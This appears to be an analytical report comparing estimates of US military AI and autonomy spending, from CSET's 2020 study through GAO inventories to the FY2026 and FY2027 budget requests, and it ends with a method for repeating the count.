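The Budgetary Assessment says that specialists who saw its analysis, including some inside the Pentagon, "largely agreed" with it. It doesn't name those specialists or say where they disagreed. The acknowledgements name two outside reviewers of the whole report, Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security and Danielle Tarraf of RAND. These checks make a gross misreading less likely, but they can't replace a count.

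A program may also take safety seriously without mentioning it in its description. The descriptions are short and public, and managers may not want to discuss a system's weaknesses in them. The military may also have a few specialised programs developing safety methods for the rest to use. Konaev and colleagues credit DARPA with leading this research and list ten of its efforts. These include Assured Autonomy; Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which deals with attempts to fool AI systems; and Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which aims to make a system's reasoning clear to its users. Others, such as Learning with Less Labels, have a less obvious connection to safety, so it isn't clear how the list was chosen.

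The report's best argument for spreading the work more widely is that researchers who think about robustness early should leave fewer problems to fix when the military tests the finished system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, similarly argues that brittleness and vulnerability to attack are design problems, and that the chances for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. ARI wants certification before the military awards a contract.

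The budget study's own recommendations include nothing specific on safety and security. Konaev and colleagues cover these in a joint summary of the budgetary and strategic studies, where they ask the Pentagon to emphasise safety and security at every stage, from first design to monitoring in use. They also want it to work with companies on safety research for self-driving systems, while giving priority to robustness problems that the private sector neglects. They argue that systems that keep learning after deployment should be traceable, and that the United States should agree common standards with its allies and look for ways to cooperate with China and Russia on AI safety.

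Konaev and colleagues also wrote that AI systems were "largely unsuited for operational deployment", because opponents could manipulate them and they couldn't reliably handle new situations. Since that 2020 judgement, the military has gone ahead with deployment. The Department of War now uses the Maven Smart System to support command decisions and offers commercial AI models to its whole workforce through its GenAI.mil platform. Use on this scale shows that the military finds the systems valuable, but not that it has solved the problems CSET described. HFES, the professional society for human factors research, maintains in its statement *The AI Danger In the Making* that AI is still not ready for critical applications and can impair the judgement of the people who supervise it. The society's members study this problem, which gives them expertise but also an interest in its getting more attention.

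In its FY2027 overview, the department promises resources to evaluate AI tools in real time and to "test and validate new autonomous systems to expedite delivery", but it gives no dollar figure or research program for this work. To find out whether assurance research has grown since 2020, someone would have to read the program descriptions in the newer justification books and publish the count, which the 2020 report did not do.

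## Checking the estimates against other counts and later budgets

CSET's component-level estimate for AI research averages $2.0 billion a year from FY2018 to FY2020. The Pentagon's figure for AI in FY2020 was $927 million, and two outside analysts estimated $1.36 billion and $4.0 billion. The figures differ mostly because each count includes different things.

### The Pentagon's figures for FY2020

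The Pentagon reported $927 million for AI and machine learning and $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) also lists $927 million as the department's unclassified investment in AI, up from just over $600 million in FY2016.

Later figures of the same kind were incomplete, although that one sounds like a complete total. *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the department's AI requests as $841 million for FY2021 and $874 million for FY2022. An official of the Joint AI Center told the auditors that these figures covered the center's operating budget and some other investments, but not everything the department spent on AI.

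The Pentagon's $927 million and CSET's yearly average of $2.0 billion can both be right because they cover different sets of programs. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's figure included $268 million for the Joint AI Center, and Konaev and colleagues note that it also covered Project Maven. If it included Maven's whole request of $221.2 million, the two efforts made up more than half of the figure, and both lie outside the books and budget stages that CSET searched. CSET could then have counted at most $438 million of the same money. The remaining $1.5 billion or so in CSET's average went to components that matched an AI keyword but weren't included in the Pentagon's figure.

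People used the official figure as a total anyway. *Pentagon Underinvesting in Artificial Intelligence* (Harper, 2019) cited Susanna Blume of the Center for a New American Security, who noted that $927 million was only about 0.13% of the $718 billion defence request. With a count of $4.0 billion, the share would have been 0.56%, which is about four times as large but still small.

The official autonomy figure is a poor guide to trends. It fell from $3.7 billion in FY2020 to $1.7 billion in FY2021, but the label also changed from "unmanned and autonomous systems" to "autonomy", so a narrower definition may explain some of the fall.

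### Two outside counts of the same budget

In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, written for Bloomberg Government, Cornillie (2019) searched the whole RDT&E request, from basic research to systems already in use, for five terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network" and "predictive analytics". The search found 346 activities worth $4.0 billion. Konaev and colleagues mention this count in a note but give the number of activities as 222, which is the number for the military services alone. Those 222 were worth $1.6 billion. DARPA had another $506 million and the Office of the Secretary of Defense $1.3 billion, which leaves about $0.6 billion for other agencies. Nearly half of the $4.0 billion was therefore outside the budget books that CSET searched.

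The fairest comparison between the two searches is at DARPA, because almost all of its budget is S&T money. Cornillie's five terms found $506 million there for FY2020, and CSET's 99 terms found an average of $529 million a year. The two searches may have picked out different activities, but the longer list seems to have added little money at DARPA. The few general terms probably account for most of the money found.

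Autonomy terms make a much bigger difference. When Cornillie added just "autonomy" and "autonomous", the count rose to 678 activities worth more than $7.9 billion.

Cornillie also tested for "AI-washing", where managers exaggerate the role of AI to attract money. The same five terms appeared in only 123 activities, worth $1.4 billion, in the FY2019 request. Of the 346 activities in FY2020, 92 were new and 254 continued from the year before, so at least 131 of the continuing ones must have gained a keyword. More than 70 of them had no recognisable AI component in the FY2019 request. Cornillie allows that some of these programs may really have added AI to existing tools. Even so, more than a quarter of the continuing activities are open to doubt, which gives a rough idea of the size of a problem that CSET raised but did not measure.

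Changes in how budget documents describe programs matter most when measuring growth. Cornillie's total nearly tripled in a year, and new activities account for only $1.0 billion of the $2.6 billion increase. CSET applied the FY2020 descriptions to earlier years too, and its maximum estimate for AI rises by only 7% from FY2019 to FY2020. Some of the difference in growth reflects actual funding outside the budget books CSET reviewed, including the Joint AI Center's, but changes in wording probably account for much of it.

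Chad Peltier took a different approach in *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (2020). Peltier first sorted 1,200 research programs by hand into categories such as AI, autonomy, hypersonics and quantum technology, then used them to train a random forest, a model that combines the results of hundreds of decision trees. The model gave more weight to words that were frequent in a program's description but rare elsewhere, and sorted about 10,000 more programs from the FY2020 and FY2021 requests. It did significantly better than a simple keyword search.

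CSET's Budgetary Assessment put AI at $1.36 billion in FY2020 and $1.98 billion in FY2021, and autonomy at $3.5 billion and $2.8 billion in the same years. Each program went into a single category, so none was counted twice, but the figures don't show how far AI and autonomy overlap. A program that used AI to steer a drone, for example, had to count as one or the other. One broad applied research program covered autonomy, cyber, quantum technology and several other fields, and the model classified it as quantum.

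Peltier concluded that the model had picked up some false positives, because the Pentagon reported only $841 million for AI in FY2021. The model probably did pick up some, but the comparison doesn't show this, because the Pentagon's figure was never a full total of its AI spending.

The table compares the counts in billions of dollars. CSET's figures are yearly averages for FY2018 to FY2020, and the others are for FY2020.

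| Count | Coverage | AI | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Selected efforts | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Peltier | All RDT&E stages, one category per program | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Konaev and colleagues, by component | S&T stages, services and DARPA | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Cornillie | All RDT&E stages, whole department | 4.0 | no separate figure |

CSET's autonomy figure covers the fewest budget stages but is well above both the Pentagon's figure and Peltier's, which adds to the suspicion that the general words on CSET's list inflated it. CSET's AI estimate looks more reasonable, since it falls between the other two outside counts.

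### Counting contracts

Contracts record what the military has agreed to buy, including finished products that an S&T count leaves out. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) is a well-known contract-based study, but it counts China's purchases. It identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spends at least $1.6 billion a year on such equipment, "roughly equivalent" to what the US military spends.

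The South China Morning Post reported the American figures in that comparison as $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI and $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. These ranges closely match the Pentagon's FY2021 figures at the low end and Peltier's FY2020 figures at the high end. The comparison is therefore between a minimum for Chinese equipment purchases and partial counts of American spending, so it can't firmly establish which country spends more.

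A later CSET study found 300 US military AI contracts from April to November 2020, spread among 249 vendors, only 36 of which won more than one. For China it counted 119 contracts in the same eight months, about a third of the number in *Harnessed Lightning*, so contract counts evidently depend on definitions too. According to the study, the pandemic disrupted buying in those months, so the pattern may not be typical.

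### The Pentagon's attempt to count its own projects

Congress told the Pentagon to catalogue its AI work, and the Joint AI Center produced a first inventory in April 2021. It listed 685 projects. GAO's February 2022 report on AI in weapon systems, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, breaks them down:

| | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
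| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| **Total** | **602** | **83** | **685** |

The inventory left out classified projects and anything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the budget documents for those weren't machine-readable. It also gave no total cost, because AI has no budget line of its own and the documents don't show how much of a project's cost goes to its AI. CSET, working from outside the department, had faced the same problem.

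GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent method for tracking it. An existing reporting system for information technology budgets had captured only 135 of the 685 projects, and its rules exempted AI built into weapons. The Joint AI Center sorted the projects into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling". This distinction is useful, but the department considered the definitions too sensitive to publish, so nobody outside it can apply them.

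GAO made seven recommendations in March 2022 and now lists six as implemented. It closed one, for a plan covering the AI inventory and its budget data, after the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap with milestones. The department addressed another, for common terminology, with a memo in September 2023. The recommendation still open is for guidance on which organisations are responsible for what. The department had not published the main directive on this by August 2025, when it reorganised the office in charge.

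GAO asked for a plan to produce the inventory and budget data, so "implemented" doesn't necessarily mean that the department published a spending total.

### The FY2026 and FY2027 requests

The FY2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Sherman (*Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, 2025) searched the justification documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" and found the terms in 348 budget lines, all of which a congressional committee would have had to read to track the funding. Of these lines, 62 were for procurement.

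The FY2027 request is far larger. The Department of War asks for $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, which links sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. In billions of dollars, the total consists of:

| | FY2027 request |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal", government-owned computing infrastructure (mandatory funding) | 46.0 |
| Integrating AI into platforms, systems and workflows | 6.8 |
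| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| AI research and development | 2.2 |
| Not itemised (calculated) | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **58.5** |

The department introduces the list with "including", so the missing $1.2 billion isn't necessarily an error. Elsewhere in the same overview, it describes the whole $58.5 billion as investment in AI, without mentioning command and control. The research line, less than 4% of the total, is the nearest equivalent to CSET's $2.0 billion a year, but nothing identifies it as funding for the S&T stages.

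The department also requests $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Drone Dominance, an initiative to buy drones quickly and expand the industry that makes them, accounts for $39.2 billion of this. The initiative includes another $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones.

One figure in this part of the request is confusing. The overview's budget summary gives $20.6 billion for countering unmanned systems, including the $14.4 billion from Drone Dominance. The briefing slides, Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), give $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems" on top of Drone Dominance, with examples such as one-way attack drones and the MQ-25 refuelling drone. A later chapter of the overview uses the same examples but puts them under the heading of counter-drone technology. The summary's figures, in billions of dollars, suggest what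 happened:

| | Drone Dominance | Other (calculated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 39.2 | 14.8 | 54.0 |
| Countering unmanned systems | 14.4 | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| **Total (calculated)** | **53.6** | **21.0** | **74.6** |

The summary's $20.6 billion is a row of this table. It is close to the total of the slides' "Other" column, $21.0 billion. Both ways of adding the figures give a combined total of about $74 billion, consistent with the slides' headline of "over $74B". But adding the summary's $20.6 billion for counter-drone work to the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance counts $14.4 billion twice.

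Congress had still not settled FY2027 defence funding by early December 2026. Much of the new money also depends on a later reconciliation law, which the Department of War assumes will provide $350 billion in mandatory funding, including all the money for the AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance. Without that law, the AI total would drop from $58.5 billion to $12.5 billion. The autonomy total would drop from $54.0 billion to $14.8 billion, a little above the $13.4 billion for FY2026.

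Section 211 of the House defence bill proposes a budget certification for research. The certification would help with the problem CSET described only if it required separate figures for AI.

CSET had asked for clear totals, the overlap between AI and autonomy, and the amount for basic AI research. The FY2027 overview partly meets the first request, with a headline figure for each field and a partial breakdown, but it gives no figure for the overlap or for basic AI research. The money for integrating AI covers "maneuvering" and "sensing", which are also functions of autonomous vehicles, so adding the two headline figures to get $112.5 billion could count some money twice.

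### How to repeat the estimate

An updated count would have to cover more of the budget and still allow a comparison with 2020.

1. Start with the research books that CSET used, then add the Space Force and the other defence-wide agencies. Include every RDT&E stage, but keep a separate subtotal for S&T. Add the procurement books, which list purchases by line item instead of program element, so CSET's three-tier method won't carry over directly. Check operations and maintenance accounts by hand where no machine-readable file exists, and show mandatory funding separately.

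2. Run the 2020 keyword lists unchanged to get a comparable figure, then run updated ones. Besides "AI" and "large language model", the AI list needs "generative AI" and "foundation model". The search should match "AI" only as a whole word in capitals, or it will find every "aircraft" and "maintenance" program. "Transformer" is risky because it is also a piece of electrical equipment. The autonomy list has "unmanned" but lacks "uncrewed", "drone" and "remotely operated".

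3. Label remotely operated machines and counter-drone systems separately. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground may have very little autonomy, and a gun that shoots drones down may have none.

4. Check the matches by hand. Because a few large components can dominate the total, read all the expensive ones and a random sample of the rest. Two people should judge each description independently against written criteria, and record whether AI is the main purpose, a part of the work or only a passing mention. If 150 of 200 sampled matches are relevant, about 75% of matches are real, give or take six percentage points. The share of money that is relevant may be quite different, so calculate it too.

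5. Sample the descriptions that didn't match as well. CSET had 2,025 components with no AI term. If a sample of 200 turned up four real AI projects, the search would have missed about 40 in all, though the true number could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 100. A language model could now read every description, with the hand-checked samples as a test of its accuracy.

6. Publish the component, PE and maximum estimates with the overlap between AI and autonomy. To measure growth, match programs across years and look for those that gained a keyword while their work stayed the same, as Cornillie did.

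The S&T subtotal is worth keeping because only it can be compared with CSET's 2020 figures, but it would leave out most of the new money. The whole S&T request for FY2027 is $25.7 billion, so even if all of it went to AI, most of the $58.5 billion would fall outside S&T. Much of the autonomy money is also for stages after S&T, including $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $13.5 billion for a logistics network to keep them running.
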